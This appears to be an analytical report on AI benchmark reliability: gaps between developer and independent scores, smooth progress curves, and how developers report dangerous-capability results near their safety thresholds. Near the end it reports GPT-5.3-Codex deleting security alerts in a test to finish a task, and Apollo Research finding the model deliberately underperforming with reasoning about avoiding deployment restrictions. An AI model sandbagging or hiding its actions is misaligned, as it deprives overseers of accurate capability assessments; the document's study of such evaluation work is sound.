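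Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had published a score on the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. They found a difference that large in only 7.2% of all model-benchmark pairs with several reporting parties, but many of these roughly 900 pairs presumably have no scores on a matching metric to compare.

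In many of the cases behind the 51.9% figure, neither organisation is the developer, so the figure is not the share of developers' scores that are wrong. GPT-5's scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, ranged from 84.7%, reported by the website LLM Stats, to 98.9%, reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On MMLU-Pro, Hugging Face gave Llama 3.2 20.9% and Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models of very different sizes, so the two scores may not describe the same model. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic matching of names can confuse one benchmark with another, which would create false disagreements.

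Differences in test set-up could explain many of the real gaps between published and independent scores. For example, an evaluator with a short limit on answer length will mark a model wrong for running out of space on a question it would get right under a longer limit. But outsiders can seldom tell whether this happened, because 96.5% of the results are reported without at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test, such as temperature or maximum answer length. In the 180 cases where both a developer and an outside evaluator reported a result, the outside evaluators gave 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers gave none.

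Chance accounts for some of the rest, since the 5% limit is the same whatever the size of the test. On 198 questions, two honestly reported single runs would differ by more than 5 points about 5% of the time if the standard deviation between runs is 1.8 points. In Miller's less consistent example, a gap that large would occur 22% of the time.

Disagreement also depends heavily on the test. Of the 166 models with MMLU-Pro scores from more than one source, only six had scores that differed by more than the limit. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test like GPQA Diamond, and its scores agree almost as well as GPQA Diamond's do.

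### o3 and FrontierMath

The best-known discrepancy involves FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored just over 25% on the test. Earlier leading models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch AI tested it and got about 10%, according to Crouse in *OpenAI’s o3*.

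Chance can't explain a gap of 15 points, because the standard error of the difference would be about 3.7 points with 180 problems in one test and 290 in the other. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch AI listed other possible reasons, including that OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computing power and a different set of problems. When OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, presented the result, he mentioned "aggressive test-time compute", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation for each answer. OpenAI's December figures also included a lower score that matched what Epoch AI later found.

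The released model also differed from the December version. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said every released version used less computing power than the one it had measured. The December version had scored 75.7% at a low compute setting and 87.5% at a high one, which cost an estimated $34,400 per puzzle. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse.

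ARC Prize, an outside organization, also measured a high score for the December version of o3. That makes it more likely that the 25% on FrontierMath was a real result for an expensive version that customers never received. The figure was about 15 points too high for the model OpenAI sold. The distortion came from reporting one version's best result under a name later used for another. Meta did much the same with Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, although OpenAI presented its figure four months before the release.

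A similar gap appeared with the smaller o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported the model solved over 32% of the FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, while Epoch AI got 11% with its own scaffold. OpenAI's model also did nearly as well on the hardest problems as on the whole set, but Epoch AI's runs of o3-mini at a medium setting went much better on the easiest problems than on harder ones. Either a better scaffold or a stronger internal version of the model might explain both differences.

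People were more suspicious because of OpenAI's ties to the test. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It also had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was setting aside as a check, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the arrangement. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A much lower score on the 50 protected problems than on the others would suggest that access had helped. The drop from 25% to 10% doesn't show whether it did, because OpenAI had access to the problems before both tests.

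Independent scores can also be wrong. Epoch AI estimated from a sample, when it introduced FrontierMath, that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026 it released a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). A wrong answer key usually lowers a good model's score, so the earlier published and independent scores may both have been too low.

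Some scores are only partly independent. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, a study of which problems any model could solve, OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on the benchmark 16 times and Epoch AI graded the answers. Outside grading guards against lenient marking, but whoever runs the model still chooses the set-up and perhaps which runs to submit.

### Why some gaps are small and others large

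*dQwen3.5* (2026) introduces a language model that refines a whole block of text instead of writing it word by word, and re-tests four competing models. Across 18 comparisons with published scores, the median difference was about 2 points, but two programming scores differed by roughly 13. Dream-7B's published HumanEval score, for example, was 57.9, but it got 44.5 in the new test. The paper attributes both large gaps to how the original scripts generated answers or cleaned them up before scoring. The developers had an interest in low scores for their rivals, but the close agreement on the other scores suggests that they tested the rival models fairly.

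The null result on GPQA Diamond doesn't conflict with the large effects found in experiments, because a multiple-choice test leaves developers few decisions to make. Programming and agentic tests leave them many more, as the scaffold experiments showed. Epoch AI warns that its GPQA result may not carry over to other benchmarks.

Developers may also be more afraid of being caught on some tests than on others. In the simple theory described earlier, a developer inflates its scores less when the penalty for exaggeration is higher. Anyone can repeat GPQA Diamond cheaply, and Epoch AI routinely does. Few people will repeat an agentic test that takes days to run and uses an undisclosed scaffold. If that reasoning is right, inflation should be greatest on the tests with the fewest independent scores, and the available comparisons would understate it. Checking this would require paying for independent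 runs of a random sample of published agentic results.

*The novelty exposed* (2026) reviewed 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that 22 included scores for other companies' models that were partly or entirely copied from other reports. Developers had re-tested the competing models under one set-up in only eight reports, and only eight included any third-party evaluation. Copying can be unavoidable, but it puts results from different set-ups in the same table.

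Published scores can also change within hours. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on one test. Less than three hours later the score was 78%, and by the time Fortune (2026) published its account it was 83%. OpenAI had also given reporters a draft in which Astra scored 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, but the live version gave 99.99%. The company said it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. ARC Prize's own results include both 98.6% and 99.9%, at different levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI may simply have replaced one accurate result with a higher one.

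Independently rerunning a developer's published scores doesn't reveal the scores it left out. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiles 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, about 10% of the more than 52,000 possible combinations. Most of the gaps probably have innocent explanations, because many benchmarks didn't exist when a model came out or don't suit it. But a developer that reports a tenth of the possible results has plenty of opportunity to pick flattering ones, even if every score it publishes is accurate.

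Outsiders could test for selective reporting by running models on the benchmarks that their developers skipped. They could use the equation from Ho and colleagues to predict each model's score from its other results. If developers were reporting selectively, scores would fall below the predictions more often on the skipped benchmarks than on the published ones.

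## Whether incentives explain the smooth curves of AI progress

The best published score on a benchmark often rises smoothly over the years, although one might expect a jump from each of the few major technical advances in AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* that part of the smoothness comes from how researchers try to set records.

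Getting the most out of a new technique takes a lot of tuning, and a team has much less reason to keep tuning once its model holds the record. The team stops and publishes, and other teams adopt the technique and tune it a little further. If a technique could cut an error rate from 5% to 4%, but each team stops 0.2 percentage points below the previous record, the advance will appear as five small steps instead of one large one.

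Unlike a developer in the partial-adjustment model, these researchers don't hold back a gain they already have. Their published scores are accurate, but the series understates what the technique could achieve with more work.

### The ImageNet example

Greenblatt's main example is batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a neural network during training so that their average and spread stay stable. He considers it a relatively large advance, because removing it would greatly harm current models. Yet the paper that introduced it lowered the record top-5 error on ImageNet only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. Greenblatt thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their result once they had the record.

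That paper, Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015), suggests another explanation. It improved on the 6.67% error of GoogLeNet, the earlier system it built on, by about 1.8 points. This step looks small because a rival team had reported 4.94% in the same month, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). That team had also made a large advance, from 8.06% in the 2014 ImageNet contest. When two teams make similar progress at the same time, the second to publish moves the record only by the difference between their results, even if neither stopped early.

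The difference was also tiny, at 0.12 points, or 120 of the 100,000 test images. Each score has a standard error of about 0.07 points, so the gap is not statistically significant if one treats the two scores as independent.

Later in 2015, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues) reported 3.57% with ResNet, a much deeper type of network. Greenblatt mentions ResNet as a likely exception to his argument. Two months later, *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (2016) reported 3.08%.

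| System | Published | Top-5 error | Improvement on the previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.67% | |
| Deep Image | 2015 | 5.98% | 0.69 points |
| Rectifier networks | February 2015 | 4.94% | 1.04 points |
| Batch normalisation | February 2015 | 4.82% | 0.12 points |
| ResNet | December 2015 | 3.57% | 1.25 points |
| Inception-v4 | February 2016 | 3.08% | 0.49 points |

The first two figures may not be exactly comparable with the others, because Ioffe and Szegedy list them as results on a separate set of validation images. Even so, the largest step is ten times the smallest, so this part of the curve is not very smooth up close.

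ResNet won the 2015 contest, and contests may weaken the incentive to stop early. Entrants don't know what score their rivals will submit, so they have reason to keep improving after passing the old record. But outside the contest, the rectifier networks beat the record by more than a point. Their paper's full title includes "Surpassing Human-Level Performance", so that team may have been aiming at a different threshold.

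Not all benchmarks have smooth curves. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes some where scores improve continuously, such as ImageNet, some where they stagnate, and some where they stagnate and then improve in a burst. It also says that new records on established benchmarks win researchers widespread recognition. If researchers want records on all these benchmarks, that incentive alone can't make a curve smooth.

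### Could a sudden advance still happen?

One reply to Greenblatt accepts that incentives add intermediate points to the curve but argues that they don't prevent sudden advances. If the first working version of a technique beats the record by a wide margin, its inventors can't stop just past the record.

This matters in the debate about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, will arrive gradually or suddenly. Greenblatt thinks smooth benchmark curves are a poor reason to expect smooth progress in a future with much more investment, because researchers may have different incentives. Another commenter doubts that the incentives would differ much, since many people would still be working hard on tiny improvements to whatever measure they cared about.

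The same commenter says that jumps are more common early in a technology's development. The first aeroplane to fly more than a few kilometres was a sudden advance, while airliners now improve modestly each year. On this view, whether to expect jumps in AI depends on whether it is already a mature technology. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* says that large jumps are rare in technology generally. If so, smooth progress in AI needs less special explanation, and record-chasing is only one of several possible explanations.

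### Other reasons for a smooth curve

Greenblatt discusses some alternatives in a second post, *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*. Progress may come from many small discoveries, or from engineers improving many parts of a system at once. If a release combines 25 independent improvements, and each varies by as much as its average size, the total varies by only 1/√25, or 20%, of its average. A reply adds that variation falls as more people search for discoveries, and that researchers tend to find the biggest ones early.

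Steady growth in computing power would also produce steady progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability on their scale rises with the logarithm of training compute, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. Leading models gain 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms account for perhaps 0.3 of that (the plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5), and more compute presumably accounts for much of the rest. Developers can plan their spending on compute years ahead, but they can't plan when they will have new ideas.

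Frequent releases make a large improvement look gradual. When Ho and colleagues include older data, the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units and the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0. Many people found the second gain less impressive, possibly because OpenAI released several notable models in between, including GPT-4o and o3, so users never experienced the whole gain at once. The estimate for GPT-3 is less reliable than the others because few early models have enough scores.

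Combining many tests into an index removes more of the variation. If steps on each test have variance V and any two tests have a correlation of ρ, the average of K tests has steps with variance

V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K]

With ρ = 0.5 and ten tests, this is 0.55V. Adding more tests barely helps after that, because the variance can't fall below 0.5V.

Many charts also show only the highest score so far, which can never fall. In the earlier example of six models, the neutral score falls from 58 to 57 at the third model, but a chart of records would stay at 58. Plotting only the records reduces the variance of the steps between models by 27%, without anyone changing a score.

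### Scores near a test's ceiling

Another reply to Greenblatt points out that differences between scores mean much less above 90%. Little room for improvement is left, and some of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. Scores can no longer make large jumps, so the curve flattens regardless of how capability changes.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, called saturation, in 60 text-based benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish and approach the highest level observed. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by an estimated standard error. The index is 1 when the scores are identical and approaches 0 as they spread out.

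By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (an index of at least 0.7). Saturation was more common among older benchmarks and those with fewer questions. The share rose from 43% of benchmarks less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant in this simple comparison.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate the results. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the first and fifth models score 90% and 88%. Their method treats the test as having 100 questions, which gives an index of 0.81, or high saturation. With the usual formula, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors, so the models are easy to distinguish. When they switched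 to the real number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same saturation category.

The index also doesn't distinguish a solved test from one on which all the leading models are stuck at a similar low score. A new technique could still lead to sudden progress on the second kind.

Keeping test questions private is a common defence against memorisation and might therefore delay saturation, but it can't stop models from reaching the ceiling by becoming more capable. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to rule out a large effect. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

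### How the vertical scale changes the curve

Whether a curve looks smooth depends partly on its units. Suppose capability rises in equal steps and the score follows the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use. Starting from 50%, the scores would be 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99%. Progress seems to slow down, although capability rises steadily. A double step from 95% would add only 4 points, while a half step from 50% would add 12.

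Plotting the log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the score as a fraction, undoes this compression and makes the steps equal again, but only if the S-shaped curve describes the test correctly. If one new skill lets a model solve 60 similar problems in a set of 300, its score jumps by 20 percentage points, and no standard formula will show that the problems were nearly the same.

Time horizons stretch the scale in the opposite direction. Ho and colleagues convert their capability units (C) into an estimated time horizon in minutes with the formula exp(3.69C − 4.58). By this formula, the gain of 0.21 units from GPT-4 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 4 minutes, while the smaller gain of 0.14 units from o3 to GPT-5 adds about 73. The same progress looks like a sudden take-off on a chart in minutes, but like a fairly straight line on a chart in capability units or in minutes on a logarithmic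 axis.

Batch normalisation also looks like a large advance when measured by training speed. With it and some related changes to training, Ioffe and Szegedy's network matched the original network's accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps. A chart of training speed would have shown a large jump in the same month that the record error fell by 0.12 points.

### What smoothing would do to an early warning

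A sudden acceleration in AI progress would give governments and developers less time to prepare safeguards, so they would want to notice it early. Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could detect one. They simulated models whose capability improved at a steady rate and then faster, generated benchmark scores with random noise, and fitted two straight lines joined at an unknown date. The method detects an acceleration if the second line is steep enough compared with the first.

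With moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54%. If the pace of progress really doubled in 10 out of every 100 cases and the method detected all of them, there would be 10 correct alarms and about 34 false ones, so only 23% of alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate further.

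In the best fit to real data, progress sped up in spring 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just short of the twofold threshold Ho and colleagues had set, and adding data from before 2023 reduces it to about 1.7-fold. Separate research on time horizons found a similar change in 2024, which makes a real acceleration more plausible than the false-alarm rate alone would suggest. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the real change may have been more gradual than the method assumes.

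Suppose developers hold back half of the gap between their last report and their true capability, as in the partial-adjustment model. If true progress doubles from g to 2g per release, the next three reported steps are 1.5g, 1.75g and 1.875g. They average about 1.7g, so a method that requires a twofold acceleration could miss a real doubling. True scores would be 2g above the old trend after two releases, but reported scores would take about three. With releases every three months, someone using that threshold would notice the acceleration about three months late.

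Smoothing also reduces scatter, the main obstacle to detection in the simulations, and that might offset part of the delay. But this would help little against a developer that always reports a gain of g, whatever its true gain. After four releases at the doubled pace, its true capability would be 4g ahead of its reports, and the published trend would not have changed.

Record-chasing creates a different risk. If researchers stop tuning a technique early, it may have unused potential that nobody has measured. A change in incentives could lead someone to exploit all of that potential at once, and nobody could have foreseen the jump, even from independent tests of earlier models.

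### The missing before-and-after test

Researchers could also use the before-and-after comparison suggested earlier for rule changes to test for smoothing. They would fit a trend to the reported scores before and after a stake appears, preferably in log-odds to reduce ceiling effects, and measure how much the scores scatter around it in each period. If the stake caused smoothing, the scatter should be smaller after it appears.

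The variance could fall for other reasons, such as more frequent releases or more careful averaging. A control benchmark of similar difficulty but with no stake would help separate these from smoothing. One would then subtract the change in log variance on the control from the change on the tied benchmark. Independent scores for the same models would also help, because they should stay as scattered as before if only the reporting has changed.

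To see how much data this needs, start with the tied benchmark alone. If the scatter is normal and there are n independent releases in each period, the logarithm of each estimated variance has a sampling variance of about 2/(n − 1). The difference between the two periods then has a sampling variance of 4/(n − 1). A test at the usual 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a halving of variance when

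n ≈ 1 + 4(1.96 + 0.84)²/(ln 2)² ≈ 66

This means 66 releases before the stake and 66 after it. The control benchmark adds its own sampling error, so the comparison needs about 132 releases in each period if scores on the two benchmarks vary independently. If the same models are scored on both benchmarks and their deviations from trend have a correlation of 0.7, much of the error cancels out and about 68 releases in each period are enough.

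Real data would probably require more:

- **Chance error in the scores.** Holding back gains doesn't necessarily reduce measurement noise. If noise makes up a third of the original variance and stays the same, halving the rest cuts the total by only a third. Detecting that takes about 192 releases per period.
- **Related releases.** A developer's successive models often share data and methods. If deviations from the trend have a correlation of 0.5 from one release to the next, the basic figure of 66 rises to about 110.
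- **Extreme values.** Ho and colleagues found that one test of their data was consistent with normal scatter, but three others rejected it. If extreme values are moderately more common than in a normal distribution (a kurtosis of 5 instead of 3), the basic figure doubles to about 131.

A developer that releases six models a year would need 11 years to produce the 66 scores required for one period, so researchers would have to pool scores from several developers. Ideally, they would compare each developer with its own trend so that differences between companies don't count as scatter. Even Ho and colleagues' large dataset averages only 35 scores per benchmark, about a quarter of the 132 that the simplest version of the test needs for both periods.

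No published study appears to have tested whether scores vary less on benchmarks that developers advertise. In the closest work, Ho and colleagues studied optimised-for benchmarks by testing whether capability estimates are higher on the advertised ones. Until someone tests the variance, a smooth curve is weak evidence that incentives have smoothed it, because compute growth, frequent releases and averaging would produce a similar curve.

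## How developers report results near their own safety thresholds

Developers' safety reports are one of the few places where a score appears alongside its consequence. When a company releases an advanced model, it usually publishes a system card (also called a model card or model report) describing how it tested the model and which safeguards it chose. On dangerous-capability tests, a score below the threshold is more convenient for the developer than one above it.

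Each company has its own scale. Anthropic's policy sets AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, and ASL-3 adds stronger defences against misuse and model theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classifies dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. A High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it is released, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, with alert thresholds that warn staff when a model is getting close to one.

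### Eight decisions

The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's joint system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The Gemini classification comes from a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The Codex rows use OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which also gives scores for earlier models, and the last row uses OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

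| Model | Danger | Test and score | Published limit | Decision and stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons | Planning trial: 2.53 times the control group's score | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant extra risk from 5 | ASL-3; too close to rule out the danger |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Biological weapons | Same trial: 1.70 times | Same | ASL-2; below the level of concern |
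| Claude Opus 4 | Automated AI research | Internal research tasks: 0.355 | 0.6 | ASL-4 not needed; well below the limit on most tests |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyberattacks | Skills test: 4 of the 12 hardest challenges | None | Alert threshold crossed, capability level not reached; still failed most hard challenges |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cyberattacks | Cyber Range: 60% | None | Not High; missed at least one internal limit |
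| GPT-5.2-Codex | Cyberattacks | CVE-Bench: 87%; Cyber Range: 53% | None | Not High; not consistent enough |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyberattacks | CVE-Bench: 90%; Cyber Range: 80% | None | Treated as High; met all internal limits, so High not ruled out |
| GPT-6 Astra | Cyberattacks | Finding stated in words | Definition in words | Critical; can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance |

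Only the three Claude rows let a reader compare a score with a numerical threshold. Magic, a company that builds AI for programming, set an explicit threshold in its policy of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public test of programming problems. If its models scored above that, Magic would have to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests before developing them much further or releasing them.

Anyone who ran LiveCodeBench could tell whether a model had crossed Magic's threshold. Magic also had little reason to put less effort into testing, because customers for a programming model want a high score. But skill at programming problems is only loosely related to danger. A fixed threshold can also treat scores of 49% and 51% differently, although on a 400-problem test each has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

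### The two Claude 4 decisions

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25%, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%.

Because the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4, so no model could have reached the upper limit of 5. Anthropic gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two groups' scores, no model could have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The lower limit of 2.8 was attainable and corresponded to an average of 70%. Opus 4 fell 7 points short of that average.

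The trial was too small to measure these ratios precisely. Anthropic reported the averages with margins of 11 to 13 points. If those margins are standard deviations among nine people per group, the 95% interval for the ratio is roughly 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. If they are 95% margins, the intervals widen to 1.4 to 4.4 and 0.9 to 3.0. Sonnet 4 is clearly below 2.8 only if the margins are standard deviations. Anthropic also acknowledged that the Sonnet 4 group had used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model.

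In another pair of tests, the models attempted long virology tasks. Anthropic treated scores below 50% as ruling out the danger, scores above 80% as indicating it, and scores in between as needing more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%, and Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%. Anthropic described Sonnet 4 as below the upper threshold, but both its scores were also above the lower one. The further evidence was more reassuring, since Deloitte's experts found Sonnet 4 about as helpful as its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

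When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it explained that its policy requires the stronger safeguards if a model reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. Opus 4 therefore received them even though it scored on the favourable side of 2.8. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the threshold, but the policy doesn't specify how far below a model must be.

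### OpenAI's unpublished limits

OpenAI used three cyber tests to help classify GPT-5.3-Codex. The first is a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. The second, CVE-Bench, tests whether models can find and exploit real flaws in web applications, and OpenAI uses it to measure consistency. The third, Cyber Range, simulates whole attacks on a computer network. A model must pass a limit on each test, which OpenAI calls a canary threshold, to be a candidate for the High category, but passing all three isn't enough to prove that it belongs there.

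OpenAI didn't publish the limits, though its explanations allow a guess at one. It said that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency. If that was because of the model's CVE-Bench score, the limit must be above 87% and no higher than 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges three times each, so the two models differ by about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be due to chance alone.

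The change on Cyber Range was larger but still uncertain. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. The newer model solved five scenarios that the older one failed, and failed one that the older one solved. A sign test on those six scenarios gives a p-value of about 0.22.

The choice of scenarios also affected the scores. OpenAI added four new ones for this release, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed them all. It solved 9 of the 11 older scenarios, or 82%, but only 60% of the full set. The model would therefore meet a 75% threshold on the older scenarios but not on the full set. OpenAI has good reasons to add harder scenarios, but the same percentage threshold represents a different level of capability when the difficulty of the test changes.

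In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off security alerts, then found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and completed the task. The model failed the scenario after OpenAI fixed the flaw. Counting the first attempt as a success would have raised the score from 80% to 87%. OpenAI described the trick as realistic but unintended, so either way of counting seems defensible.

An outside firm, Irregular, found less of a jump. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded on 86% of its network-attack challenges, 72% of its vulnerability challenges and 53% of its evasion challenges. The general-purpose GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53%, although Irregular tested it with a different scaffold. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High designation as "a conservative deployment posture" and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test.

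An earlier jump in a published score did not change the classification. TechInformed reports that success on hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within a few months, yet OpenAI judged the second model below High. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor on these puzzles. A model must pass three tests, which explains this mismatch but also means that readers can't infer the classification from any one published series of scores.

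### How weak testing keeps a score low

Weak elicitation can keep a dangerous-capability score low without any false reporting. A developer might allow the model only one attempt, leave out a search tool, or reuse prompts written for an older model.

Allowing more attempts per problem can push a model's score over a safety threshold. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on 42 hard programming problems, with a threshold of 50%, or 21 problems. The model averaged 16.6 over ten runs. Suppose it solves ten of the 42 problems only 10% of the time. Those ten add one problem to the average. If a problem counted as solved when any of ten attempts succeeded, each would have a 65% chance of counting, and together they would add about 6.5. That change alone would raise the total to about 22, above the threshold.

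Anthropic once planned to score models over several attempts at a task, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised Anthropic for later scoring single attempts. He also pointed to Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on a set of AI research tasks, then recalculated the same model's score on the same tasks as about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

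He gave two further examples of large gaps. On a subset of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet, while METR got 0.51. Anthropic said in its report that differences in infrastructure made the two figures hard to compare and that it aimed to reduce those differences. Meta found low scores on one of its own cyber tests and concluded that its models posed little risk. When other researchers let models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one part of the test rose from 5% to 100%.

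Prompts also become outdated. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440 on Anthropic's internal research tasks, while the newer Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.355 and 0.365. Anthropic was still investigating, but suggested that this might be partly because the prompts and settings were tuned mainly for the older model. All three scores were well below the limit of 0.6, so better prompts might not have changed the decision, but they could have changed the apparent decline in models that improved on many other tests.

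A model can also lower its own score by refusing to answer dangerous questions, as GPT-5.2 did on 30% of one set of biology questions. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so the score it uses can be higher than the one in the published chart. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on science questions, and that its written reasoning sometimes mentioned avoiding deployment restrictions.

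Developers do try to avoid these problems. Anthropic tested versions of Claude trained not to refuse, gave them tools, and revised prompts after studying failures. On the virology tasks, it counted the best of five attempts. On one of those tasks, it reported the highest score across several versions of the model. Both choices raise a danger score, which goes against the company's short-term interest, but outsiders still can't tell how much ability the tests missed.

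### From a score to a conclusion

In a 2025 critique, Stein-Perlman mainly complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind rarely explained how their published scores supported the conclusion that a model lacked some dangerous capability, or which results would have changed that conclusion.

OpenAI, for example, said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's o3 nearly reached the ceiling of one of its four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three. He thought such results suggested that the model might already be dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it believed otherwise. OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.3-Codex gives more mixed biological evidence. On one of the same tests, which asks models to correct laboratory protocols, every model in the report's comparison scored below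 the median expert's 42%.

Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. It based its conclusion on open-ended testing, in which the model did not consistently help at every difficult stage, but it gave few details about that testing. It was more forthcoming about cyberattacks, disclosing that the model had crossed the alert threshold and that a revision within months might reach the full capability level.

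Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic gave limits for many tests, but called two of them absurd. One was the limit for the planning trial, part of which no model could have reached, as calculated above. The other required a model to match or beat experts on more than 80% of 33 questions about biological weapons. If ties are rare, a person as good as the experts would be expected to do that on only about half the questions. Both Claude 4 models did so on 17, which looks more like expert-level knowledge than a comfortable margin of safety. Anthropic considered the human grading on this test unreliable.

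None of the three companies seems to have published a detailed reply. Anthropic offers a partial defence in its system card, saying that some biological limits and results are too sensitive to publish but that its outside testing partners receive the complete assessment. The company has also acknowledged that some earlier tests lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, although it believed the effect was small.

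One reader defended the high limits on other grounds, arguing that tests seldom require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them and still be of limited use in a real project. That is a reasonable argument for setting a limit above the expert average, but it doesn't explain why a company would choose one particular number, or no number at all.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex partly addressed the criticism. It linked each cyber test to a skill found in past attacks, and described the tests' weaknesses and where the previous model had fallen short. Outsiders can now follow the reasoning but can't check it, because the report doesn't state the limits.

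### Checking the reports against a standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned complaints of this kind into a checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist has 28 items, or 23 if alternatives such as human and automatic grading are counted together. The items include how many questions a test has, which version of the model took it, what testers did to bring out its abilities, and which results would rule a danger in or out. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a report can meet every item and still describe a poor test.

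Two analysts usually scored each test separately for a review of the o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, and all three authors then settled disagreements. At least one report met 16 of the 23 items at least partly, and 8 of the 16 fully. No report met the other seven. Individual tests did worse:

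| Report | Best-documented test: items met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 11 of 23 |
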